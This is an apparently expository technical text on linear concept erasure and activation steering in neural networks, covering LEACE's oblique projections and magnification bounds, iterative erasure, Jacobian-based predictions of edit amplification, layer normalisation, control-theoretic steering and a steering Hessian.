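With k classes, step 2 finds the component in a subspace of up to k − 1 dimensions instead of along one direction. If Σ has no inverse, the eraser uses a pseudoinverse instead and doesn't change directions that have no variance.

In the original coordinates, this is usually an oblique projection. Guardedness determines the direction that the eraser must flatten, δ, but not the plane that the points land on. LEACE chooses the plane that gives the smallest mean squared change to the activations. A perpendicular projection along δ takes each point to the nearest point of its own plane, but projecting along δ onto a different plane can make the mean squared change smaller. Belrose and colleagues proved that no other affine eraser that guards the concept does better, however the different directions are weighted when measuring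 the change.

Suppose X and the label Z are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the activation is (X, X + Z). Only the second entry contains information about the label. The perpendicular projection and LEACE both erase the label completely, but LEACE changes the activation less. The projection sets the second entry to zero, a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first entry, a mean squared change of 1, because the two entries differ by Z.

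### How much an eraser can magnify

A small average change can hide a very large change to some activations. Define the *magnification* of Q as the most that it can lengthen any vector. For a matrix of the form δgᵀ/(g·δ), this is ‖δ‖‖g‖/|g·δ|, so for LEACE

‖Q‖ = ‖δ‖ ‖Σ⁻¹δ‖ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = 1/cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the mean difference and the least-squares probe. The complete eraser, I − Q, can lengthen vectors by the same factor, as for any projection that removes some directions and keeps others.

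The condition number κ of Σ limits this factor. Let m and M be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹, so that M/m = κ. Write δ in terms of the eigenvectors, and use its squared coordinates, divided by ‖δ‖², as weights that add up to 1. Then cos θ = avg(t)/√avg(t²), where t runs over the eigenvalues of Σ⁻¹ and avg is the weighted average. Every t lies between m and M, so (t − m)(M − t) ≥ 0, which rearranges to t² + mM ≤ (m + M)t. Averaging gives

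avg(t²) + mM ≤ (m + M) avg(t).

The sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the left side is at least 2√(mM · avg(t²)). Dividing through gives

1/cos θ ≤ (m + M)/(2√(mM)) = (κ + 1)/(2√κ).

This is a form of Kantorovich's inequality. For large κ, the bound is about half the square root of the condition number.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 100 and 0.01, so Σ = diag(100, 0.01) and κ = 10,000. Let δ = (1, 0.01). Then Σ⁻¹δ = (0.01, 1), which is 88.9 degrees away from δ, and

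```
Q = | 0.5     50   |
    | 0.005   0.5  |
```

The magnification is 50, the most the bound allows. A deviation of 1 in the second entry makes the eraser subtract 50 from the first. Yet the mean squared change on the data is only 50, the least possible for any eraser that guards this concept. The perpendicular projection has a magnification of 1 but a mean squared change of 100, because it removes almost everything in the first entry.

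Condition numbers of real features can be well above 10,000. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured 91,000 and 310,000 for 1,024-entry features from V-JEPA2, a video model, on two datasets of hands touching objects. The bound would allow magnifications of up to 151 and 278, but the actual values depend on the angle θ and may be much lower. When they used these covariances for erasure, Jin and colleagues raised every eigenvalue to at least a ten-thousandth of the largest. This *eigenvalue floor* limits the condition number to 10,000 and the magnification to 50.

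Sampling noise can also produce a large magnification. In the earlier example with directions A and B, noise turned the least-squares probe almost perpendicular to the mean difference. An eraser built from that sample would have a magnification of about 45, compared with 1 for an eraser built from the true averages.

### Inputs unlike the fitting data

Exact LEACE never increases the variance in any direction on the data used to fit it. In whitened coordinates it is a perpendicular projection, which cannot increase variance, and converting back to the original units preserves this property. The factor of 50 in the example applies to changes in the second entry, whose standard deviation in the fitting data is only 0.1. A change of that size shifts the first entry by 5, which is half of the first entry's standard deviation.

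The danger comes from inputs that vary more in such low-variance directions than the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose a new kind of text raises the variance of the second entry from 0.01 to 1 and changes nothing else. The total variance rises by about 1%, from 100.01 to 101, but the mean squared change made by LEACE rises from 50 to 2,525, which is 25 times the new total variance.

Ridge regularisation reduces this risk:

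| Matrix inverted | Magnification | Mean squared change, fitting data | Mean squared change, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ (exact LEACE) | 50 | 50 | 2,525 |
| Σ + 0.1 I | 8.4 | 85 | 154 |
| Σ + I | 1.4 | 98 | 99 |
| None (perpendicular projection) | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Every eraser in the table satisfies Qδ = δ, so the regularised ones still remove the entire mean difference. However, regularisation makes an eraser change ordinary activations more. With Σ + I, the change is almost as large as for the perpendicular projection.

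Belrose and colleagues encountered unstable erasers when they removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In some models, the activations at certain layers grew until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The outputs never became invalid with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses perpendicular projections, but SAL damaged predictions more. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the average activation, which may explain part of the difference.

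To fix this, they computed the total variance after erasure and, if it exceeded the original total, mixed the oblique projection with the perpendicular one until the two totals matched. Any such mixture still removes δ. Exact LEACE cannot raise the total variance of the data it is fitted to, so their explanation for the growth, that oblique projections can lengthen vectors, is incomplete. The check should never have triggered, yet they report that it solved the problem, which suggests that the computed projections were not exact. Rounding error from inverting a nearly singular covariance matrix is a plausible cause.

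Editing several layers also creates unfamiliar inputs, since each eraser changes what later layers receive. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order, each on activations that the earlier erasers had changed.

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) hypothesise in *MANCE* that edits damage other concepts more when they move activations outside the region that natural inputs occupy. Their eraser takes small steps and gives less weight to directions in which nearby activations vary little, whereas whitening gives them more. Applying their method after existing erasers, including LEACE, consistently reduced the concept information that nonlinear probes could recover.

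### Flipping or replacing a concept

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the edit h − βQ(h − μ), where β = 1 erases the concept, β = 2 flips it, and larger values exaggerate its opposite. The paper proves that setting β = 2 reverses the covariance between activation and label with the smallest possible mean squared change. If the activations have zero mean and the identity matrix as their covariance, erasing and flipping reduce to ordinary perpendicular projection and reflection.

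In the two-entry example, the flip is

```
I − 2Q = |  0      −100 |
         | −0.01    0   |
```

The complete map replaces the first entry with −100 times the second, and the second with −0.01 times the first. Its magnification is 100, which is twice that of the eraser and the maximum for κ = 10,000. The flip is a reflection in whitened coordinates, so it preserves lengths there. Only whitening and unwhitening can lengthen a vector, and together they do so by a factor of at most √κ. On the fitting data, the flipped activations have the same variances as the originals, 100 and 0.01, so checking those variances would not reveal a problem.

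A flip works in both directions, so one that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles into horses. It also assumes that every example belongs to one of the two classes. For a one-way replacement, Gaintseva and colleagues derive a different map. Let c₁ and c₂ be the covariances of the activation with the presence of the source and target concepts. With one source and one target, their map adds

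(c₂ − c₁) (Σ⁻¹c₁)ᵀ(h − μ) / (c₁ᵀΣ⁻¹c₁)

to h. The most that this can lengthen a vector is 1/cos θ multiplied by ‖c₂ − c₁‖/‖c₁‖, where θ is now the angle between c₁ and Σ⁻¹c₁. Unlike an eraser, the map therefore depends on how strongly the activations represent the source concept. Gaintseva and colleagues note that it breaks down when c₁ is zero. If c₁ is merely very small, the map exists but can magnify enormously.

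One experiment tested the methods on SDXL, an image generator, by replacing horses with motorcycles. All the methods worked on prompts for horses. On prompts for motorcycles, a score for how well the images matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3 with the LEACE flip but stayed at 70.7 with the one-way map.

An experiment on Llama-2-7B-chat replaced toxicity with helpfulness and measured how well the model still expressed four unrelated concepts. At β = 5, the version without whitening reduced this score from 8.46 to 3.11, while the LEACE flip and the one-way map left it at 8.47 and 8.48, respectively. The version without whitening can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 4, so high magnification does not explain the drop. The experiment used ordinary prompts, for which the average change matters more than the worst case.

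### Small covariances and sudden deletion

An eraser can also be unstable without magnifying anything. Q depends on the direction of δ but not on its length. LEACE therefore removes one complete direction for any nonzero δ, however small, but removes nothing when δ is zero. This means the eraser does not change continuously with the data, which violates one of Hadamard's conditions for a well-posed problem.

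The consequences are more serious for concepts with many dimensions. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) considers an activation made of four independent factors. The concept to erase is a vector with four entries, containing one factor exactly and noisy copies of the other three, with correlations of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3. After scaling, the covariance matrix between activation and concept is diagonal, with entries 2, 0.7, 0.003 and 0.006.

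This matrix has full rank, so its columns span all four dimensions. An eraser must send every column to zero, and only the zero matrix does that. LEACE therefore replaces every activation with the average, deleting all four factors. It would do the same if the two smallest entries were a million times smaller, but if they were exactly zero, it would keep both of those factors intact.

Covariances estimated from a sample are almost never exactly zero, so noise alone can give the cross-covariance matrix between activations and concept full rank. But erasure can delete the whole activation only if the concept has at least as many dimensions as the activation. Erasing a yes/no label removes only one direction, and erasing 18 part-of-speech tags removes at most 17.

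Tello Ayala and colleagues propose removing only strongly shared directions. Their method whitens the activations and the concept vectors with ridge regularisation, finds the correlations between matching directions, and removes the directions whose correlation reaches a threshold. In the example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 preserves the two weakly related factors. Tello Ayala and colleagues also prove that the error in the resulting erasure operator is at most a constant times the errors in the estimated covariances, provided those errors are small and no correlation lies too close to the threshold.

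The method gives up linear guardedness in return, since a linear classifier can still recover the weakly shared parts of the concept. This is acceptable for the method's purpose, which is to find out what a medical model uses beyond the features that experts selected, but not for hiding a sensitive attribute.

### Iterative erasure and the choice of coordinates

An older method, *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), trains a linear classifier, removes the component of the data along its weight vector by orthogonal projection, and repeats until new classifiers fail. It often needs many rounds because each round removes the classifier's direction instead of δ. If the angle between the two is θ, the first round leaves a mean difference of length ‖δ‖ sin θ. In the example with variances of 100 and 0.01, that is 99.98% of the original length. An angle near 90° therefore makes a round of INLP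 ineffective as well as giving LEACE a high magnification.

Belrose and colleagues compared INLP and LEACE at removing part-of-speech information from BERT, a language model with 768-dimensional activations. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, after which classifiers could still predict part-of-speech tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common tag.

Jin and colleagues proved that the number of rounds depends on the coordinates, although some researchers have interpreted it as the number of dimensions that a network uses to represent a concept. Let f and d be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be the sign of f. If the activation is (f, d), the probe points along (1, 0), and one projection removes all information about the label.

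If the activation is (f + d, d) instead, the probe points along (1, −1), as in the earlier comparison of probes and steering vectors. Projecting out that direction leaves a multiple of f + 2d, which still explains 13% of the label's variance, compared with 64% before the edit, so INLP needs a second round, which deletes the rest of the activation. The two activations contain the same information, since subtracting the second entry of this one from its first gives the other. LEACE needs only one step in both cases.

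Even a mild change of coordinates can make iterative erasure delete the entire representation. Jin and colleagues tested a version that removes one direction per round, using an eight-dimensional representation in which the concept occupied two dimensions. In the original coordinates, it stopped after two rounds. After they mixed the coordinates with a matrix of condition number 3, it ran for eight rounds in all 50 trials and removed all eight dimensions.

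Jin and colleagues found a similar effect in the V-JEPA2 features. They measured it by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random example with the property above a random one without it (0.5 is chance). Before erasure, probes could detect whether a hand was touching an object with an average AUROC of 0.822, both in the original coordinates and after mixing them with matrices of condition number 10. Ten rounds of erasure lowered the average for new probes to 0.665 in the original coordinates, but only to 0.776 in the mixed ones.

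Using the exact covariance to define perpendicularity removes the dependence on coordinates. In experiments, this gave the same results under every mixing matrix, apart from rounding error. But regularisation generally brings the dependence back. Adding I to Σ treats one unit of every entry as equally important, so rescaling some entries beforehand produces a different edit. Eigenvalue floors have the same drawback. Anyone who regularises an eraser therefore also has to choose the units of the activations.

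### Information left after erasure

An eraser equalises the class averages of its fitting sample, but the class averages of new data will still differ slightly after erasure. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a probe trained and tested on the erased fitting sample performs at chance by construction. Testing an eraser therefore requires a new probe and new data.

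Jin and colleagues measured the problem in a case where one direction contains the entire concept. They generated activations with 1,024 independent standard normal entries and used the sign of the first entry as the label. They estimated the difference between the class means from a sample and removed that direction with an orthogonal projection. They then trained a logistic probe on 2,000 new examples and tested it on another 2,000.

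He and colleagues give a formula for how much concept information such an eraser leaves. Use coordinates in which the variance within each class is 1. With n fitting examples, each entry of the estimated mean difference then has an error with variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser removes the estimated direction, so what remains of the true mean difference is about as long as the part of the error perpendicular to that direction. With d dimensions, its squared length is about

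(d − 1) / (np(1 − p)).

For normally distributed classes, a probe aligned exactly with this remainder would have an AUROC of Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p)))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. He et al. call this a rough upper reference because a real probe has to estimate the direction from its own data. The table compares Jin et al.'s measurements with the formula's values for their setting.

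| Examples used to fit the eraser | Measured AUROC | Upper reference |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.881 | not applicable |
| 1,000 | 0.754 | not applicable |
| 2,000 | 0.683 | 0.84 |
| 4,000 | 0.622 | 0.76 |
| 8,000 | 0.572 | 0.69 |
| True direction known | 0.499 | 0.5 |

The formula assumes that the estimation error is small compared with δ. At 1,000 examples or fewer, it would give a remainder longer than δ, and at 2,000 it is still doubtful. Where the formula applies, the measurements are well below the reference and fall as the sample grows, as expected.

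These results come from ordinary sampling error spread over many dimensions. Ill-conditioning cannot explain them, because the covariance matrix was the identity, which has a condition number of 1. Reducing the upper reference to 0.55 in 1,024 dimensions would take about 130,000 examples, split equally between the classes. If only 5% of examples had the property, it would take about five times as many. Where the formula applies, the remainder doesn't depend on the strength of the concept.

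Real features gave similar results. Jin and colleagues used LEACE with a covariance matrix shrunk toward a multiple of the identity. On one of the hand-contact datasets, the AUROC of new probes fell from 0.876 with 100 fitting examples to 0.647 with 6,000. On the other, it fell from 0.927 with 100 examples to 0.626 with 4,000.

Small subgroups make the problem worse. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays in which the permitted task was to detect a collapsed lung and the concept to hide was a chest tube, a common treatment for it. They proved that when two such labels are associated, an eraser can make the tube linearly unreadable both overall and within each diagnosis only if it also removes the difference in average activation between the diagnoses. Most patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, so making the overall averages equal for patients with and without a tube requires a difference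 between those groups within a diagnosis, to offset the difference between diagnoses.

They therefore built a version of LEACE that, within each diagnosis, equalises the average representations of images with and without a tube. Among patients without a collapsed lung, a logistic probe detected tubes with an AUROC of 0.502 when the eraser's fitting data included the patients being tested, and 0.651 when the eraser was applied to new patients. Only 170 of the roughly 16,000 images without a collapsed lung showed a tube, which left very few examples for estimating the difference between the two averages.

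## Predicting how much the network will amplify an edit

How much a steering vector or an eraser changes the output depends on the layers that follow. For small edits, the Jacobian of those layers predicts the change in output.

### The first-order prediction

As before, let J be the Jacobian of the output, such as the logits, with respect to the activation. Adding λv to the activation changes the output by about

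λJv.

The length of this change is at most λσmax‖v‖, where σmax is the largest singular value of J.

Most directions produce much less. If v points in a random direction in d dimensions, the average of ‖Jv‖² is ‖v‖²‖J‖F²/d, where ‖J‖F² is the sum of the squared singular values. The typical size of the output change is therefore

λ‖v‖‖J‖F/√d.

The worst-case amplification exceeds that of a typical random edit by a factor of √(d/r), where r = ‖J‖F²/σmax² is the *stable rank*, roughly the number of directions that share the highest gain. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the factor is 16, so someone who tried only random edits would underestimate the worst case 16-fold.

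A small part of an edit can produce nearly all of its effect. Suppose that v has length 1, with 3% of its squared length along a direction of gain 100 and the rest along directions of gain 1. If these are singular directions of J, their effects on the output are perpendicular, and the squared output change is

0.03 × 100² + 0.97 × 1² = 300.97.

The 3% produces 99.7% of this. Removing it would turn the vector by only 10 degrees but would shrink the output change from 17.3 to 0.98.

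The same applies to errors in v. Noise spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions has on average 1/4,096 of its squared length along the high-gain direction. If the gain is 100 in that direction and 1 in all the others, the network amplifies such noise by a factor of about 1.9. A systematic error, for instance from a confound in the training pairs, could be amplified by a factor of up to 100 if it lies along the high-gain direction.

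None of this requires storing J. Automatic differentiation can compute Jv directly, with about as much compute as a few forward passes. Averaging ‖Jv‖² over random vectors of length 1 and multiplying by d gives an estimate of ‖J‖F². To estimate σmax, one can repeatedly multiply a random vector by J and then by its transpose, rescaling it to length 1 each time. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) used 50 rounds of this procedure on attention layers whose full Jacobians were too large to store.

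People often add the same steering vector at every token position. The prediction is then λ times the sum of Jv over the edited positions, with a separate Jacobian J for each position. The terms can reinforce or cancel each other, so the gain at one position may be a poor predictor of the total.

### Jacobians measured in language models

Interest in these matrices grew after Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the *Jacobian lens* in 2026. The lens averages the Jacobian over many prompts and token positions and uses the result to translate activations into words.

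Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared this average with the individual Jacobians that make it up. They computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. The texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, poems and recipes. Each Jacobian measured how a small change to the activation halfway through the model affects the activation near the output at the next token.

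The singular values fell off roughly as a power law, so a few directions had much higher gain than the rest. These Jacobians leave out the effect of an edit on its own token, where the residual stream carries the edit forward directly. The decay in singular values therefore overstates how unevenly the network amplifies edits to the current token.

The average did not resemble the individual Jacobians in its singular values or singular directions. For example, suppose the Jacobian for one input multiplies the first entry of a two-entry vector by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the Jacobian for another input does the reverse. Each has a condition number of 100, but their average multiplies both entries by 5.05 and has a condition number of 1. Someone who used the average would conclude that the network amplifies all directions equally and would underestimate the largest gain by about half.

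Ostrow and colleagues show that the gain of the averaged Jacobian along any direction is the average individual gain multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how consistent the response is across later tokens, and the other measures how consistent it is across contexts. The averaged Jacobian can therefore understate the typical gain but not overstate it. If a direction has large effects that change sign from prompt to prompt, its gain in the averaged Jacobian could be zero.

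The averaged Jacobian is still useful for finding directions with a consistent effect. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) computed one for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B from 1,000 prompts. Its singular values decayed quickly. They called the top 1,536 of its 2,304 directions "live" and the other 768 "quiet", and found that probes did better on one benchmark when given only the live part of the activations. They chose this boundary after comparing several, and they caution that the quiet directions may not be an exact null space.

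The less the high-gain directions vary between inputs, the safer it is to compute them once and reuse them. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each covering only that layer. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the dominant directions for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

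The score can make the agreement look stronger than it is, because it gives most weight to the largest singular values, and one shared dominant direction can raise it a great deal. It also compares the directions in which amplified changes leave the layer, but predicting which edits a layer will amplify requires the directions in which they enter.

### High gain without high variance

The variance of activations along a direction is easier to measure than the gain, but it isn't a reliable substitute. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the averaged Jacobian implies nothing about variance, since the direction it amplifies most may account for almost none of the variance in the activations or almost all of it. In real models, the high-variance and high-gain directions overlap to some extent. The directions of highest variance had surprisingly high gain compared with random ones, and in Qwen3-14B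 they matched the lens directions after the first five.

In the final layer, a direction can have high gain but low variance. Apart from normalisation, a token's logit is the dot product of the activation with that token's *unembedding vector*, so an edit of a given size raises the logit most when it points along this vector. Guda (2026) found in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* that, in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, the predicted token's unembedding vector was nearly perpendicular to the directions along which activations varied most between prompts.

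Guda also intervened on different parts of the activation. Disrupting the few directions of highest variance changed the generated text immediately, and disrupting the next group changed it several tokens later. The remaining low-variance directions were also necessary for generation.

This can be consistent with the probing results of Emneby and colleagues, in which low-variance directions had no effect, because Guda's remainder has thousands of dimensions, which can matter together even if most have little effect alone. An edit may therefore have an effect even if it changes only low-variance directions.

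### Layer normalisation

Each layer normalises the activation before passing it to the attention part and the MLP. *Layer normalisation* subtracts the average of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, std(h). Subtracting the average cannot lengthen an edit, and the division multiplies it by 1/std(h). The edit also changes std(h) slightly, but this only cancels the part of the edit that points along the centred activation. A small edit of length ε therefore changes the normalised vector by at most

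ε/std(h).

Most models then multiply each entry by a learned scale, and the bound grows by the largest of these.

An edit of length 1 can change the normalised vector by 2 when std(h) is 0.5, but by only 0.05 when std(h) is 20. Activation sizes vary between layers, so the same steering strength can have a large effect at one layer and a negligible effect at another.

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries. Jaca and colleagues show that its Jacobian is a perpendicular projection divided by that root mean square. The output always has length √d, so the relative condition number is exactly 1. An edit of 1% of the activation's length therefore changes the normalised vector by at most about 1%. Small activations give RMSNorm a high gain without making it ill-conditioned. Standard layer normalisation can be ill-conditioned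 if the average entry is much larger than the standard deviation, because subtracting the mean then cancels most of the vector.

### Why multiplied bounds are useless

Multiplying the bounds on each layer's gain gives a valid bound on the gain of the whole network. If each of 32 layers can at most double an edit, that bound is 2³², or more than four billion, which is too large to help in choosing a steering strength.

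Measurements confirm that such products are loose. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, Jaca and colleagues found that the largest singular value exceeded 1 in the attention part and the MLP of every layer, which would allow growth throughout the network. But small changes to a token grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle, and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini-instruct.

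The main reason is that successive layers rarely stretch the same direction. If the two Jacobians in the two-entry example above belonged to consecutive layers, the product of their bounds would be 100, but applying both would leave every vector unchanged.

Normalisation also reduces the gain. MLP gain is measured from the normalised input, so a gain of 5 is only 0.25 on the residual stream if the activation's root mean square is 20. The MLP's output may also partly cancel the edit when the layer adds it back to the stream.

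Computing Jv through all the layers at once avoids the problem, because it follows one edit along its actual path.

### Whether behaviour can identify a steering vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that behaviour cannot identify a unique steering vector. Their argument requires J to have an exact null space, the set of directions with zero gain. But J depends on the prompt, so v and v + w are equivalent on every prompt only if w lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Adding a prompt can shrink this shared space but never enlarge it.

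They collected activations from 200 prompts, calculated their covariance matrix, and counted the singular values above 0.01, instead of measuring the null space of J. They found 57 to 63 such values in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated all other directions as having no effect on the output.

This method would find a large "null space" in any network. The covariance of 200 activations has at most 199 nonzero singular values, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 directions would appear null. The method also measures variance, which does not determine gain. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether the two spaces coincide. They also report a null fraction of 94.3% for a count of 57 out of 4,096, but their formula gives 98.6%.

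In their main experiment, adding random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to the steering vector barely changed the trait scores. They did not rescale the steering vector to this length, so if it was 10 units long, for example, the addition would have turned it by less than 6 degrees.

In a separate test, they made the addition as long as the steering vector and measured the change in the logits. These additions moved the logits by 54% to 84% as much as the steering vector did in Llama, and by 85% to 105% as much in Qwen. The additions were clearly not null directions for the logits, which would have left them unchanged, although part of the movement could be a harmless constant shift of all the logits.

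Venkatesh and Kurapath draw a different conclusion, because adding a perpendicular vector to the steering vector v changed the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But even a network that treated all directions alike would give a ratio of 0.71, because adding a perpendicular vector of equal length is a step of length ‖v‖, while replacing v with one is a step of length √2‖v‖.

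The ratios are lower in Llama because the swap also removes the effect of v, which was larger in Llama than the effect of a random vector. If v and the random vector move the logits by a and b in perpendicular directions, the swap should move them by √(a² + b²). This formula matches the reported values to within 7% in nine of the ten cases and to within 15% in the other.

The additions could change the logits but barely change the trait scores because a score depends on far fewer directions. To first order, a single score on one prompt depends only on the part of an edit along the score's gradient. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with that gradient, so it has about 1/64 of the effect of a vector of the same length along the gradient. This happens in any high-dimensional network, whatever the null space of J.

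The scores sometimes changed. When Venkatesh and Kurapath tested 50 perpendicular directions one by one, the average effect for sentiment was 0.27 standard deviations in Llama and 0.29 in Qwen, above their threshold of 0.2. In another test, on prompts like those used to build the vector, the average effect was about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noise in the classifiers, which may be right, but scores from such noisy classifiers would also be poor evidence of equivalence.

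A weaker version of their practical conclusion still holds. A steering vector that produces the right behaviour is not necessarily the direction the model uses for the concept, since many other vectors would produce the same behaviour.

Recovering the vector from the full logits is an inverse problem, so very small gains make it ill-conditioned even if J has no exact null space. Regularisation could make the answer stable and unique, for instance by choosing the shortest vector that fits the response reasonably well. But the researcher chooses the regulariser, and that choice is not evidence about how the model represents the concept.

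### How far the linear prediction holds

The first-order prediction omits terms that grow with the square of the edit's size or faster, and normalisation is one source of these terms. The table shows how RMSNorm changes an edit perpendicular to the activation. All lengths are percentages of the length of the vector before the edit.

| Length of the edit | Predicted change after normalisation | Actual change |
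|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 77% |
| 300% | 300% | 117% |

The actual change cannot exceed 141% for such edits, because the normalised vector only turns towards the steering vector. Once the steering strength is high enough, increasing it further does little to change the input to the next attention part and MLP.

MLPs can make the prediction err in the other direction. In most current language models, the MLP computes two sets of numbers from its input and multiplies them. Adila and colleagues' first-order formula includes the change in each factor but leaves out the product of the two changes. If both factors rise by 10%, their product rises by 21%, but the formula gives 20%. If both double, the product rises by 300%, but the formula gives 200%. Adila and colleagues warn that their analysis may fail for large edits.

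For very small changes, the prediction works well through many layers. Jaca and colleagues changed a token's starting vector by varying amounts and measured the effect in the middle of the network. The effect grew as the size of the change to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, where exact proportionality would give 1. Below a certain size, rounding in 16-bit arithmetic hid this relationship, so a small edit used to check a Jacobian should still be well above the rounding error. These changes were probably much smaller than a typical steering vector, so the result does not show that steering stays in the linear range.

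Reusing one input's Jacobian on another requires the stronger assumption that the two inputs have similar Jacobians. Skifstad and colleagues tested whether this holds well enough to be useful. They calculated each layer's Jacobian once, at the average activation of examples with the desired property. They then used the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard method from control theory, to plan an edit for every layer. The regulator balances the remaining distance from a target against the size of the edits, and accounts for how each edit will propagate through later layers. While the model runs, the method measures the activation at each layer and scales the planned edit to the remaining error.

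With this method, the share of toxic continuations fell from 4.16% to 0.18% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B. A controller with the same targets but no Jacobians reduced it to 0.80% and 0.66%. This suggests that even approximate Jacobians help, though the two controllers differ in other ways. In Qwen2.5-32B the gap was small, at 0.22% against 0.28%. The edits also made Gemma's text less natural, as measured by its perplexity under another model, which rose from 8.95 to 12.26.

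### Errors from layer to layer

Skifstad and colleagues also derived a bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. Let δᵢ be the deviation at layer i. Then

‖δₖ‖ ≤ ‖Φₖ,₁‖ ‖δ₁‖ + Σ ‖Φₖ,ᵢ₊₁‖ (mᵢ + ½Lᵢ‖δᵢ‖²),

where the sum runs over the layers before k. Φₖ,ᵢ is the product of the linearised layers from i to k − 1, with the controller's corrections included. The number mᵢ is the error that arises because the average path is not one the model would follow exactly, and Lᵢ measures how strongly the layer curves. If the corrections make the products shrink, early errors fade. If not, deviations add up, and the squared term makes large ones grow faster.

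This formula uses the size of each complete product of matrices instead of multiplying 32 separate bounds, so it can account for layers that cancel each other's stretching. The bound held at every layer in ten test runs on Gemma-2-2B. This is a fairly weak test, because each Lᵢ was estimated from the largest value in sampled runs of the same kind rather than derived as a proven limit.

Ordinary steering leaves a different kind of error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference between the desired and actual average activations as an error to correct at each layer. Most common methods apply a correction proportional to this error. In control theory, a proportional correction cannot fully remove an error that something keeps recreating.

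Suppose each layer adds 1 to the error and steering then removes half of the total. The error before each correction settles at 2, since removing half leaves 1 and the next layer adds another 1. Removing 90% each time would lower it to 1.11 but not eliminate it. Stronger corrections also make the error more likely to oscillate.

Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in a randomly initialised 150-layer model and in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They tracked how much of the initial error remained at each layer. With proportional steering, the error levelled off above zero. Adding a term based on the sum of past errors removed this remaining error but caused an overshoot. A third term, based on how fast the error was changing, reduced the overshoot.

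Skifstad and colleagues object that this method computes its corrections in advance, so it cannot respond to what happens on a particular input. The remaining error comes from a steady push by the layers and can persist even when the network amplifies nothing, so it is not a sign of ill-conditioning.

### Errors during generation

Each generated token becomes part of the input for the next, so the effects of an edit can build up over a long text. Jaca and colleagues slightly changed the vectors representing a prompt and had the model generate text by always selecting the most likely token. In about 90% of cases, the changed and unchanged runs first produced identical tokens, and the distance between their activations sometimes shrank. Then the runs produced different tokens, and the distance jumped.

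Exponential growth, the usual sign of chaos, fitted these curves poorly. The jumps occur because choosing the most likely token turns a continuous change into a discrete one. An edit that changes the difference between the two highest logits by 0.3 can't change the chosen token when the gap is 0.5, but it can when a later gap is only 0.2. After that, the model generates every token from a different text. The time of the first flip therefore depends on how close the top two logits are, as well as on the model's gain.

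Attention carries the change from the prompt to later tokens. When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, the runs never diverged. They diverged almost at once with very short attention windows and after a delay with long ones. With medium windows they did not diverge, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before any token changed.

These experiments changed the prompt once and followed the generated text in a single model. A steering vector added at every token has more chances to change which token the model chooses when the top logits are close. The Jacobian can predict the vector's effect on the next token's logits, but not the text that follows a changed token. To measure gain over a long passage, one can feed the model the same text with and without the edit and compare the logits at each position.

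## Removing the directions in which behaviour changes most steeply

The Jacobian predicts how far an edit will move the output, but a large movement may be what the user wants. Azizi and colleagues use second derivatives to look for directions that make steering unreliable, and subtract the steering vector's component along them. They report that this greatly improves the generated text, though the evidence for the improvement is better than the evidence for their explanation of it.

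### The steering Hessian

The method needs a behavioural loss that one can differentiate. Azizi and colleagues choose a target token y that signals the desired behaviour when it comes first in the answer, such as "Great" for positive sentiment or "I" for refusal (as in "I can't help with that"). The loss L(v) is the average of −log p(y) over a set of prompts, where p(y) is the model's probability for y after adding λv to the activation. The *steering Hessian* H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the entries of v. For a small step t along a direction u of length 1,

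L(v + tu) ≈ L(v) + t(g·u) + ½t² uᵀHu,

where g is the gradient of L. Reversing the step reverses the sign of the first-order term but not of the second. If uᵀHu is positive, a long enough step in either direction therefore makes the target token less likely, as long as the approximation holds.

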